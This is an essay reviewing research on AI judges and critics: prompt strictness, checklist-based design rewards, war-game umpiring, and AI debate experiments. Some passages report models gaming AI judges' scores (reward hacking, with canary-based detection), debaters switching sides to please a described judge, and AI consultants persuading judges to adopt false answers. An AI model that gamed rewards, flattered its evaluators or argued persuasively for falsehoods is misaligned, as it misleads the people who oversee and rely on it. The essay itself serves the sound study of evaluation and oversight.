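Some models in SoundnessBench seem better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones under the harsh prompt. Under the standard prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 approved 97.2% of sound proposals and 71.8% of unsound ones, a gap of 25 points. The harsh prompt widened the gap to 39 points. But d′, which measures how well the model separates the two groups regardless of how strict it is, fell from 1.33 to 1.01 when calculated from the same figures. The gap widened because the model had been approving almost everything and the harsh prompt made it stricter, even though it was no better at telling the proposals apart.

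The same calculation works for ten of the twelve models. d′ fell by more than 0.15 in seven of them and rose by more than 0.1 in none. The calculation fails for GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, which rejected practically every proposal under the harsh prompt, sound or not. The formula assumes that the evidence varies as much for good proposals as for bad ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that this assumption didn't hold in its tests of language models, so small changes in d′ mean little. Still, these figures are no evidence that the harsh prompt improved any model's judgement.

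Other experiments also find that instructions mainly move judges' threshold for approval. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave AI judges questions, candidate answers and the correct answers. More detailed prompts hardly changed the judges' accuracy, which averaged 96.5%, but they reduced the share of errors that were wrongful approvals by 28.9 percentage points. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), switching from a strict rubric to a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of four judges' verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe.

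A critic can become harsh without being asked to. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had users tell a model about a setback that lenient feedback had caused, such as a failed exam. The model could save a note for later sessions. In a new session, it assessed 40 sound arguments. Without the notes, the five models tested found flaws in at most 4% of the arguments. With the notes, four of the five found flaws in 46% to 65%. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, also compared pairs of poems in which the user's was better, and it preferred the user's poem 55% of the time without the notes and 24% with them. Because the arguments and poems were the same in both conditions, the extra objections reflect the critic's memory rather than the quality of the work.

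Strict prompts can still be useful. If running a bad experiment is far worse than missing a good one, a laboratory may want to reject most proposals. But it shouldn't conclude from a rejection alone that a proposal is bad.

Models do much better when the flaw is decisive. Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis. When GPT-5.4 judged soundness under the standard prompt, its approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. These contradictions were severe, though, and the result covers only one model. GPT-5.4 did much worse on the original proposals, which suggests that subtler faults are harder to recognise.

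### Why surviving criticism proves less

Given 100 bad plans and 100 good ones, the imaginary critic who objects to 90% of the bad plans and 70% of the good ones raises no objection to 10 bad plans and 30 good ones. A plan that draws no objection therefore has only a 25% chance of being bad. But only one plan in five draws no objection, and managers who need more plans than that will start approving some despite objections that can be weighed against a plan's benefits. In practice, "survived criticism" then comes to mean that nobody upheld a decisive objection.

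Surviving criticism is much weaker evidence for a plan than for a cryptographic scheme. An attacker who tries and fails to forge a signature has tested the property users care about. But a critic who finds no broken constraint or contradiction in a plan to sell cargo bikes in Lisbon has learned little about whether people there will buy them.

Critics also miss flaws they would recognise if they saw them. According to *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (2025), an early study of usability reviews found that one evaluator alone caught between 20% and 50% of an interface's problems, and five together caught between 55% and 90%. Suppose these shares are the chance of catching a particular problem, and that the problem had a 50% probability of existing before the review. A clean report from one evaluator then lowers that probability to between 33% and 44%, and a clean report from all five lowers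 it to between 9% and 31%.

Adding reviewers helps less than one might expect. If each reviewer had an independent 20% to 50% chance of catching any given problem, five would together catch 67% to 97% of the problems. The observed figures are lower, presumably because some problems are obvious to everyone and others are hard for anyone to see.

AI critics can share blind spots in the same way. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) reports that a general-purpose model asked to criticise scientific papers concentrates on methodology and scope, and largely neglects theory, reproducibility and fairness. To address this, the paper gives each of several critics one narrow type of failure to look for. For the cargo-bike plan, one critic could look only at import rules and another only at what happens if the distributor goes bankrupt. If a critic then found no problems, readers would at least know what it had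 looked for.

### Experiments with devil's advocates

Management researchers have tested for decades whether organised criticism leads to better strategies. In devil's advocacy, a critic attacks a plan and the planners then revise it. In dialectical inquiry, a second group prepares a rival plan from opposing assumptions, and the two sides debate before settling on a final plan.

*Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies from fifty years of research. Experiments tend to favour devil's advocacy, while case and field studies support dialectical inquiry. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the experiments found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than an unchallenged expert plan. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995) found that groups using devil's advocacy considered more alternatives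 and chose a better recommendation than groups using either dialectical inquiry or an expert's plan.

How much these findings prove depends on how each study scored decisions. In 1986 Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan used a written business case to compare devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with ordinary consensus. Fjermestad counts their experiment as evidence that both methods can improve decisions. But *The Boundaries Extended* (Chanin and Simko, 1991) points out that the scores came from judges who rated each group's assumptions and plans. If those judges favored groups that examined their assumptions, the groups required to do so would score well whether or not their strategies would have worked.

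The early field studies were weaker still. According to *A Study of Comparative Effectiveness of Problem-Solving Technologies* (Chanin, Wulwick and Shapiro, 1984), they had no control groups and measured success by the opinions of participants or researchers.

Chanin and colleagues instead used a business game, which has a scoring function. They divided 94 students into 24 teams that ran simulated companies for twelve quarters. Teams using dialectical inquiry earned an average return on investment of 16.1%, against 13.8% for devil's advocacy. A third set of teams, whose members wrote down decisions separately before discussing them and voting, earned 13.6%. Devil's advocacy therefore had no significant advantage over a method without organised conflict. Each method had only six teams, and since teams competed in the same markets, one team's gain could be another's loss.

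Even in a game, the choice of measure matters. Chanin and Simko used the same game seven years later and concluded that dialectical inquiry gave teams a better long-term position. They measured how much each team spent on factories and on research and development, but higher spending is an improvement only if it pays off.

In another experiment, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 56.5% of groups with an AI facilitator picked the correct candidate, compared with 32.6% of groups without one. The AI guided the discussion and did not act as a critic. The improvement could be measured because the right answer was known in advance, whereas nobody knows in advance whether Portugal is the right choice.

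Assigned critics may also be less useful than people who actually disagree. In an experiment with 201 employees and managers, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found that groups whose members truly disagreed searched for information in a less one-sided way than groups with an appointed devil's advocate. An AI model told to object is more like the appointed advocate than like a member who truly disagrees.

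Taken at face value, these experiments support using criticism to improve a plan before anyone commits to it. None of them tested whether plans that withstand criticism later succeed, which an evaluator would need to know before treating withstood criticism as verification.

### An audit that leaves decision quality unsupported

An evaluator can still verify parts of a decision if the report keeps those parts separate. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) demonstrates this on a trading agent that divides money among ten assets in a simulated market. The agent contains no language model. The market switches between growth, stagnation and crisis, and the agent has to infer the market's current state from past returns.

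The audit gives each of its ten claims about the agent one of four verdicts. *Supported* means that the evidence backs the claim within stated limits. *Unsupported* means that the evidence conflicts with the claim or cannot measure the thing the claim describes. *Unresolved* means that the experiment cannot distinguish between competing explanations, and *not evaluated* means that nobody ran an experiment. Five claims are supported, two are unsupported, two are unresolved and one was not evaluated.

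The evidence supports the claims that the agent's trades obeyed its rules, including a limit of 25% in any one asset, and that an auditor can trace its proposed portfolios back to logged calculations. Like the budget check on the cargo-bike plan, these are checks that a terrible investment could pass.

The agent's built-in check has not been shown to certify good decisions. Before each trade, the agent simulates 512 possible futures. The check compares an actual loss with the average loss in the worst 5% of simulated futures, then accepts or rejects the futures as a basis for planning. A score based on that comparison can't establish whether the average is right, so passing the check doesn't show that the agent has estimated its risks correctly.

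Alzahrani then switched the check off. The trades still obeyed the rules, the records stayed intact, and the agent's largest loss from a peak was 9.9%, the smallest in that set of tests. The runs were few, short and exploratory, but nothing in their results would have alerted anyone that the check was missing.

Because the market was simulated, Alzahrani could also calculate what a better-informed investor would have earned. The agent obeyed every rule, but its Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, was 0.56. A fixed mix of two simple portfolios achieved 0.78, and a policy that always knew the state of the market achieved 1.06.

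The cargo-bike company can't run that comparison, but it can keep the same kind of ledger. After repairs, three claims would be marked "supported": the plan stays within budget, its dates fit together, and the distributor costs less than an in-house team for sales below €2 million. The claim that Portugal is the best country to enter would be marked "not evaluated", because none of the critic's six objections compared it with another country.

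## Splitting a design judgement into parts that can be checked

An evaluator who can't prove that a landing page is good can still check whether its text is legible, its spacing is consistent and its layout fits on a phone. The more of these questions have definite answers, the less the verdict depends on judgement. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes how an evaluator can split an overall judgement into dimensions, such as typography and layout, and then replace the scale for each dimension with pass-or-fail checks.

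In a 2026 engineering post, Anthropic describes using this approach to improve the web pages that its Claude models design. One AI agent built pages and another graded them on design quality, originality, craft and functionality. Anthropic reasoned that "Is this design beautiful?" is hard to answer consistently, but that a model can compare a page with stated principles. The post reports better pages, but the engineer who wrote the criteria also judged the results. Anthropic also acknowledges that aesthetics "can't be fully reduced to a score".

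Splitting a judgement into smaller questions helps only if they still test the right thing, and adding more questions can't fix a poor split. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), which studies checklists as a source of training scores, concludes that a checklist is most useful when it reduces noise in the score without much change to what the score rewards.

Accuracy also depends on what the evaluator splits. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared AI judges that split an answer into claims and checked each against a reference answer with judges that assessed the answer as a whole. On ambiguous questions, whose full answers have several parts, splitting the answer made four models 7 to 16 percentage points less accurate, because an incomplete answer can consist entirely of true claims. When three of these models instead split the reference answer and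 looked for each part in the answer being judged, they were 12 to 21 points more accurate than when they judged the answer as a whole. The test suited this last method unusually well, because Zhang had created the incomplete answers by cutting reference answers in half.

The same mistake is easy to make with a web page. An evaluator who checks a restaurant's page element by element can approve every element without noticing that the opening hours are missing, so the checklist should come from the brief.

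### Why the parts may not add up

Sibley made the classic objection to this approach in *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959). He separates features that anyone with normal eyesight can point out, such as pale colours and curved lines, from qualities that take taste to notice, such as grace and balance. The qualities depend on the features, but no list of features guarantees a quality. A painting with every feature typical of delicacy may be insipid. The same feature can also help one work and harm another, as when a regular metre makes one poem powerful and another monotonous.

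Sibley accepts that features can rule out a quality. For example, a painting that consists of one or two bars of very pale blue and grey can't be garish. If he is right, measurable features can justify rejecting a page as badly composed, but they can never establish that it is well composed.

Adding up separate scores also fails to capture how well the parts go together. Suppose hand-drawn lettering suits hand-drawn pictures and plain lettering suits photographs, but the mixed combinations clash. If an evaluator scores lettering and pictures separately and adds the scores, the two matching pages have the same combined total as the two clashing pages, because each pair contains the same lettering and pictures. The matching pages therefore can't both score higher than both clashing pages, whatever scores the evaluator chooses. A new criterion for how well lettering and pictures go together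 would fix this, but someone has to judge it. One such criterion is Anthropic's design quality, which covers whether the page feels like a coherent whole.

In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, Sadler (2009) similarly argues that many pieces of university coursework would get different grades if they were graded by fixed criteria than if they were graded as a whole. This would happen even if no assessor made a mistake, because fixed criteria often miss what is special about a work. He makes an exception for tasks whose criteria cover everything that quality could mean. For example, a method for solving a class of technical problems may need only to work, run efficiently and handle difficult cases. We can't tell from his argument which grade is right when the two differ, and he accepts that nobody can independently validate a teacher's judgement.

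Neither argument shows how much of a particular judgement the measurable parts can account for. For landing pages, an evaluator can find out by testing whether the measurements predict which pages designers prefer.

### Five layers of checks

Choubey, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, ran this test while training a small model to write the code for landing pages. The training rewards the model for pages that score well. The system checks pages in five layers:

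- *Hard gates* test whether the page builds, displays without errors, contains a reasonable amount of content and avoids known ways of cheating. A page that fails any gate scores zero. If the task is a repair, another gate rejects any fix that makes the page worse in some other measured respect.
- *Render metrics* are formulas applied to the page as a browser displays it at four screen widths. They cover properties such as text contrast, spacing and alignment.
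- *Rubric judges* are two AI judges that mark the page against criteria written for its brief. One sees a screenshot, and the other reads the code and the measurements. They don't mark anything that a render metric already covers.
- *Relative preference* comes from a tournament among eight pages that the model made for the same brief. A page's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins.
- *The expert panel* consists of three to five senior designers who choose between pairs of pages without knowing which system made them. Their choices never enter the reward, but they determine which metrics and rubric criteria may.

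The system combines the scores as follows:

R = G × max(0, w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + w₄S₄ − penalties)

G is 1 if the page passes every gate and 0 if it fails one. Each S is a score between 0 and 1, and the weights w add up to 1. The penalties discourage padded pages and unnecessary editing steps. In the paper's example, the model has built a page from a brief and passed every gate:

| Part of the reward | Score | Weight | Contribution |
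|---|---|---|---|
| Functional tests (13 of 14 passed) | 0.93 | 0.1 | 0.093 |
| Six render metrics | 0.89 | 0.3 | 0.267 |
| Rubric judges | 0.76 | 0.3 | 0.228 |
| Tournament | 0.67 | 0.3 | 0.201 |
| Penalties | | | −0.020 |
| **Reward** | | | **0.77** |

AI judges supply the rubric and tournament scores, so more than half of this page's points still depend on judgement. The tournament score also depends on the other seven pages. If they had been better and this page had won only a third of its comparisons, its reward would have been 0.67 with no change to the page. Its reward of 0.77 therefore can't be used to compare it with pages made for different briefs.

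### Four tests for a measure of design quality

A script can count how often the letter *e* appears on a page, but the count says nothing about the design. Choubey and colleagues let a metric or rubric criterion into the reward only if it passes four tests:

- *Agreement with experts.* The experts pick the better page in each of a set of pairs. Where the measure gives the two pages clearly different scores, the higher score must go to the experts' choice at least 85% of the time.
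- *Response to planted defects.* The researchers damage one aspect of a page, such as its contrast, and then repair it. The score must fall and recover in at least 90% of cases.
- *Resistance to tricks.* The researchers build pages to fool the measure and pair them with pages that experts prefer. The measure may score the trick page higher in at most 20% of pairs.
- *Stability.* Repeated measurements must agree at least 90% of the time, even if the window size changes slightly or an AI judge runs again.

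A measure can pass some of these tests for the wrong reason. Suppose the longer page happens to be better in most of the expert pairs. Page length would then pass the agreement test and be perfectly stable. But lowering the contrast of the text wouldn't change it, and anyone could raise the score by padding the page.

One metric can also offset a trick that raises another metric's score. Choubey and colleagues give the example of making every gap on a page the same size, which raises the score for consistent spacing but lowers the score for proximity, the principle that related items should sit close together. However, proximity failed the admission tests, so the reward includes the spacing metric without the metric meant to offset it.

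The agreement test used only 240 pairs in all. By the paper's own calculation, estimating an agreement rate to within five percentage points takes about 385 pairs for each dimension, so measures close to the 85% threshold could have fallen on either side of it by chance.

### What passed, and what experts preferred

Seven of the 16 render metrics passed: contrast, spacing, type sizes, consistency of components, hierarchy (whether important elements stand out), behaviour at different screen sizes, and accessibility. Six of the ten rubric dimensions also passed. The judges' marks for copywriting, craft and conversion (how well a page persuades visitors to act) did not pass, and the researchers had too few pairs to test the tenth dimension, whether a page followed its requested artistic direction.

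A fixed procedure computes all 16 metrics, so the nine excluded metrics were no harder to check than the seven included ones. One of the nine measures whether the code uses the project's named colours and sizes instead of arbitrary values. It was excluded because the experts judge what they see on the screen, but it may still matter a great deal to a developer who has to maintain the page.

Composition is the largest gap, since only one of its four metrics, hierarchy, entered the reward. This fits Sibley's argument, because composition depends on how the elements work together. A script can confirm that two boxes line up, but the page may still look lopsided. Seeing the page helped with layout, where the judge with the screenshot agreed with the experts 14 percentage points more often than the judge with the code. On seven of the ten dimensions, the difference was at most five points.

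On kinds of task that Choubey and colleagues had kept out of training, experts preferred the trained model's page to the untrained model's in 60.0% of 400 comparisons, with a 95% interval of 55.1% to 64.7%. The improvement is modest but unlikely to be chance. The researchers had set a target of 60% in advance, and the true rate could easily be below it. The interval also treats the 400 choices as independent, although a handful of designers made them all. When the researchers gave the untrained model an automatically improved prompt, the trained model won only 55% of 200 comparisons, which is compatible with no difference.

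These results cover one small model (4 billion parameters) and one kind of work, long landing pages. A different panel might have accepted different metrics, and nobody has tested whether the same seven would pass for dashboards or mobile apps.

The researchers also measured how much reward the model could collect without doing the task. For tasks that required adapting a desktop page to smaller screens, an untouched page still passed its functional tests and so earned 0.48, above their limit of 0.4. A score that combines many parts can therefore be fairly high even when the most important part is missing.

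A model in training may also learn to raise the AI judges' scores without making better pages, which is a form of reward hacking. To catch this, the system tracks a separate score, called a canary, from experts or from an AI judge kept out of the reward. If the reward judges' scores for one type of task trend upwards over a set number of steps while the canary stays flat or falls, a quarantine rule sets that type of task aside for a person to review. For example, a rise from 0.60 to 0.75 in the reward judges' scores would trigger the rule if the canary fell from 0.58 to 0.57. But a steady rise in the canary from 0.58 to 0.59 would prevent quarantine, even though it would show almost no improvement. The rule also fails if the canary is an AI judge that overrates the same pages.

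### Why agreement can't admit a measure of originality

The trained model met six of its seven success criteria. It missed the one for distinctiveness, which measures how much its pages for different briefs differ. The distinctiveness score fell slightly on the held-out tasks, from 0.47 to 0.454, but nothing in the reward would have prevented a larger drop.

Choubey and colleagues had two candidate measures. One detects common default choices, and the other, "slop distance", measures how far a page's style is from the average style of the untrained model's pages. Neither can pass a test of agreement with experts, because an unusual page may be better or worse than a conventional one. Suppose experts prefer the more unusual page in half of all pairs. A perfectly accurate measure of unusualness would agree with them 50% of the time, far short of the 85% needed to pass. It would fail because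 it doesn't measure quality, even if the client wants an unusual page.

Comparing pages in pairs also can't reveal that a model keeps repeating itself. A designer comparing two pages for a dentist might prefer the tidy one with a large photograph at the top, then make the same choice for a bakery and a law firm. Each choice could be right, yet all three businesses would end up with the same page.

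Without a measure of originality, the AI judges' own taste dominates. In tasks that asked for a particular artistic direction, 80% of the reward came from AI judges, and Choubey and colleagues say this part of the reward favours the judges' central taste. The wording of criteria can have a similar effect. Anthropic found that telling its agents the best designs are "museum quality" pushed the pages towards one look.

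Choubey and colleagues propose testing whether a page follows the direction in its brief. Experts who disagree about whether a page should look like a 1970s concert poster can still agree on which of two pages looks more like one. This measure could pass an agreement test and would reward unusual pages only when the client wants them. The untrained model scored 0.532 for distinctiveness with the improved prompt, which called for an explicit direction, so the model was capable of more variety.

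### Which criteria designers agree about

A measure can't agree with all the experts when they disagree with one another. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), a graphic design dataset unrelated to a research-proposal dataset of the same name, measured how far designers agree on nine criteria. Each criterion had its own set of 80 briefs for work such as posters, flyers and logos. Four image models each produced a design for each brief, and ten professional designers, in two groups of five, ranked the four designs.

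The study reports agreement as Kendall's tau. When two designers rank the same four images, there are six pairs of images to compare. Tau is the number of pairs they put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by six. Random rankings give a tau of 0 on average, and identical rankings give 1. The last column below converts tau into the share of pairs that two designers order the same way, which averages 50% for random rankings.

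| Criterion | Group | Tau | Same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested text appears correctly | Following the brief | 0.224 | 61% |
| Layout matches the brief | Following the brief | 0.182 | 59% |
| Overall preference | Following the brief | 0.163 | 58% |
| Overall preference | Aesthetics | 0.159 | 58% |
| Mood and tone | Aesthetics | 0.147 | 57% |
| Colours match the brief | Following the brief | 0.144 | 57% |
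| Visual hierarchy | Aesthetics | 0.128 | 56% |
| Typographic craft | Aesthetics | 0.119 | 56% |
| Colour harmony | Aesthetics | 0.103 | 55% |

Agreement tends to be higher on whether a design follows its brief than on how good it looks. Choubey and colleagues cite these results as evidence that designers agree more about typography than about colour harmony, but the difference is mainly in judging whether the requested words appear correctly. Designers agreed hardly more on the choice and spacing of type than on colour.

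The table also gives little evidence that splitting a judgement makes people agree more. Designers in the aesthetics group agreed slightly more on which design they preferred overall than on any of the four aesthetic criteria. The differences are small and could come from the briefs, which were different for each criterion.

The designers on this panel were so divided that even a measure that always picked the majority's favourite would match only 74.1% of their individual choices. The 85% threshold in the landing-page study is therefore realistic only when one page is more clearly better than the other.

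Zhu and colleagues describe the 74.1% differently, as the rate at which one designer agrees with the majority of the other four. But their formula counts the designer's own vote as part of the majority. Leaving that vote out, and counting a tie among the other four as half an agreement, lowers the figure to about 60%. Nine existing AI systems agreed with the majority in 49.9% to 54.3% of pairs, and a small model trained on the dataset reached 61.1%. By the corrected figure, the trained model is about level with a designer, rather than 13 points worse as the published figure suggests. The six general-purpose AI judges were all fairly small open models, so the results don't show how well the strongest current models would do.

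Zhu and colleagues also conclude that the designers share a weak common taste and don't fall into camps. They looked for cycles, in which a majority prefers design A to B, B to C, and C to A, and found no more than random voting would produce. But camps needn't cause cycles. If three designers share one ranking and two share another, the majority always matches the ranking of the three, so there is no cycle. TASTE (graphic design) therefore doesn't rule out two camps, in which case an average would misrepresent the smaller one.

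### Who decides which criteria are checkable?

Some criteria are hard to check even though they seem close to questions of fact. Zhu and colleagues also asked the designers to flag content that departed from the brief, and the designers' agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.14 in one group and 0.17 in the other. The share of images flagged for a major departure ranged from 3% for one designer to 26% for another.

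Before writing checks, someone has to decide which criteria a fixed check can settle and which need a judge. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, tested whether language models can make that decision about rules for AI agents and regulated businesses. For example, a few lines of code can settle whether a firm has kept its logs for 24 months, but not whether a disclosure is "adequate".

Four models labelled 832 conditions from six sources, including the EU's AI Act, guidance from the US financial regulator FINRA and the rules of a working credit agent. The models agreed almost perfectly on obvious cases (kappa 0.92 to 0.99) but much less on regulatory text (0.20 to 0.50).

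Rhodes then looked at the conditions that all four models called checkable. On regulatory text, 97% of these labels were right. Some models tended to call too many conditions checkable and others too few, so requiring all four to agree removed most of the mistakes. It also removed most of the correct labels, and the panel identified only 32 of the 153 checkable conditions.

On the credit agent's rules, unanimous labels were right only 83% of the time. Seven of the 41 conditions that all four models called checkable needed judgement. Here the models shared a bias towards calling conditions checkable, which Rhodes attributes to rules that sound mechanical. For example, one rule refers to a field called *customer_consent_logged*, which the agent fills in itself. Code that looks up this field would confirm only that the agent recorded consent, not that the customer gave it. A similar mistake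 on a landing page would be to check for a "clear call to action" by searching the code for a button with that label.

An evaluator can't avoid the problem by choosing the most cautious model, because a model that is cautious on one kind of text may not be on another. GPT-4o wrongly classified 1% of the judgement conditions in regulatory text as checkable, the lowest rate of the four models, but 71% of those in the agent's rules, the highest rate.

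The 83% figure depends partly on how Rhodes counted. The credit agent's rule-set marked 20 of its 24 "judgement" conditions as needing both a check and a judge. If those count as checkable, at most four of the 41 labels are wrong, and precision is at least 90%. The stricter count is still reasonable for anyone who plans to run the check alone, because the check would miss the part that needs judgement. The labels treated as correct for regulatory text may also be wrong, because a language model assigned them.

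More detailed instructions made the models agree more often, but not reliably on the right answer. Rhodes gave them a step-by-step procedure with worked examples, which produced a new consensus on 71 regulatory conditions. That consensus was right 57.7% of the time, whereas always answering "checkable" would have been right 74.6% of the time. With a different set of equally correct examples, the new consensus was right 75.9% of the time.

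Another approach is to write the check and see whether its results match an AI judge's, although a check can match a judge by reproducing the judge's mistakes. Rhodes found that checks matching the judge in early cases also tended to match it in later ones, but the share of conditions that were truly checkable did not rise steadily with the match rate.

Rhodes therefore proposes testing how the check behaves. The check must read only data that the agent can't alter, its result must change when the relevant data change, and it must give the same result when someone rewords the record. On the credit agent's rules, this procedure admitted 20 conditions, of which 17 (85%) were truly checkable. The unanimous panel's rate was hardly lower, at 83%, and the panel admitted more than twice as many conditions.

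The planted defects in the landing-page study work on the same principle, since they show whether a score responds to what it is supposed to measure. Neither procedure can show that a check covers everything its criterion requires. One of the credit agent's rules contains three obligations, and the check written for it tested only one. Similarly, a contrast metric could respond to every planted contrast defect and still pass a page whose type is too small and tightly packed to read.

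## Referees who must weigh arguments instead of checking a demonstration

A referee can confirm that an image file crashes a photo viewer by opening the file. This takes a minute, and the result doesn't depend on how well the tester argues. Many objections to a plan or design can't be tested this way, so the referee has only the arguments on each side. Weighing them takes longer, and the people who supply the arguments also choose which facts the referee sees. This makes it much harder to meet the condition that a check be quick and independent of the tester.

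### Rigid and free war games

Armies faced this problem in the nineteenth century. The Prussian army trained its officers with *Kriegsspiel* (German for "war game"), which Henning, in the *British Journal for Military History*, calls the first professional war game that any military introduced. Teams of players wrote orders for imaginary troops on a map, and an umpire decided what happened to the troops.

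Under the older, rigid rules, if one team ordered a battalion to storm a village, the umpire looked up the situation in a table, rolled dice and read off the losses. Apart from the dice, this was a scoring function, because another umpire with the same roll would have reached the same result, and a player who suspected a mistake could check the table.

But the rules grew slow and cumbersome. According to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Distant History (including First Generation war games)*, many players also began exploiting them to win instead of studying tactics. This was an early case of reward hacking.

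In 1876 Julius von Verdy du Vernois, a Prussian officer, published a book proposing what became known as free Kriegsspiel. According to the Hoover Institution's archive, umpires would use their own expertise instead of charts and tables. They could then allow for exhausted troops or a manoeuvre the tables did not cover. Games became faster, and officers played more often.

The free game depended heavily on the umpire. Course notes on opanalytics.ca say that it worked well when umpires had considerable experience, and that players found their rulings plausible. But a plausible ruling can still be wrong about what would have happened in battle, and a losing player no longer had a table to check it against. Turnitsa (2016), in *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, observes that war-gamers still use many methods of adjudication, each with strengths and weaknesses.

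An AI judge that picks the better of two market-entry plans works like an umpire in free Kriegsspiel, the Prussian wargame in which umpires ruled by their own judgment instead of fixed rules. Players could at least ask which campaigns the umpire had fought in. An AI judge has no such record, so its users need experiments to find out how good its rulings are.

### Debate and consultancy

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge, either a person or another model, picks one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. To test whether hearing an opponent helps the judge, experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. In many of these experiments, the researchers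 assign that answer and make it wrong about half the time.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate and consultancy on 121 claims about COVID-19. Experts had already checked each claim against journal articles, so the correct answers were known. The judges were 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and it could cite sources. Each session lasted three rounds, and the judge could ask questions.

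The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debate sessions and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancy sessions. Debate's advantage came mainly from judges with mainstream views, who finished at 71.1% after debate and 55.9% after consultancy. Sceptical judges finished at 69.0% and 64.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Debate helped, but the judges still got three in ten claims wrong after hearing both sides, even though every claim had a documented answer. It was also slow, since each session took about 11 minutes and covered one true-or-false claim. A referee would need about five and a half hours for a market-entry plan that makes 30 such claims.

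### Persuasion and accuracy

A persuasive consultant may change the mind of a judge who was right to begin with. Rahman and colleagues recorded each judge's first answer, so these cases can be separated from those in which the judge was wrong at first. The table below is calculated from their figures for consultancy.

| | Consultant was right | Consultant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant argued against the judge's first answer, and the judge switched | 74.7% | 50.7% |
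| Consultant argued for the judge's first answer, and the judge kept it | 89.6% | 81.1% |

Consultants who argued for a false answer persuaded half of the judges who had believed the true answer to change their minds. If consultants are right half the time, knowing that one changed a judge's mind raises the chance that the consultant is right only from 50% to 60%.

The judges' confidence was also a poor guide. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The judges scored slightly better than that after debate, at 0.231, but after consultancy they scored 0.335, worse than if they had ignored the adviser and always said 50%.

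When a question has no known answer, researchers can measure persuasion but not accuracy. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates on 145 subjective questions drawn from a pool of mostly moral dilemmas. They first asked four models for their own views and dropped any question on which a model's answer changed with the wording. The four models then debated one another, and a fifth, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

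Before some debates, a model read a description of the judge and chose which side to argue. The researchers had written each description to clash with the model's own view. The models often switched to the side that the described judge would favour, and they switched much less often when they had no description. A company that tells an AI adviser what its board thinks may therefore get arguments for the board's opinion instead of the adviser's own view.

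When the debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured the second speaker in all but one pairing of models. A referee can reduce this effect by having both sides write at the same time and then reading the arguments in both orders.

The models won more often when they argued for their own views. Carro and colleagues (2025) take this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge is also a language model and may share the debaters' views. It chose the same side of a question in about 85% of repeated debates, even though the debaters changed. If most models lean the same way on a dilemma, a debater who argues for its own view is usually also arguing for the judge's.

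In a separate test, GPT-5 compared individual arguments without being told which ones matched their author's view. It rated the arguments that models made against their own views as clearer and more relevant. So the better-rated arguments tended to come from the side that lost more often, though neither result shows which side was right.

### When the judge can check what the critic says

Judges can do better when an argument contains something they can test. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from examples. A proposer writes a solution and defends it. A critic, played by the same model, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The consultancy version has no critic.

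The study measures judges by macro-F1, which averages how well they identify correct solutions and how well they identify incorrect ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The researchers also reviewed transcripts to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had done its own checking.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from adding a critic (points) | Judge did its own checking, without and with a critic |
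|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, although the first gain shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. In the other two, the judges checked less once a critic had spoken and summarised the critic's opinion as if it were testimony. Those critics were also no better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so the judges had little to learn from them.

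Elasky and colleagues conclude that two conditions must hold: the critic must be better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge must test the critic's claims. This is reasonable, but five pairings can't establish it. Both conditions failed in the two pairings that showed no gain, so the study can't show whether either failure alone would have prevented a gain.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Later rebuttals changed few verdicts and didn't improve the scores. For a referee with limited time, a single independent critique may be nearly as good as a full debate.

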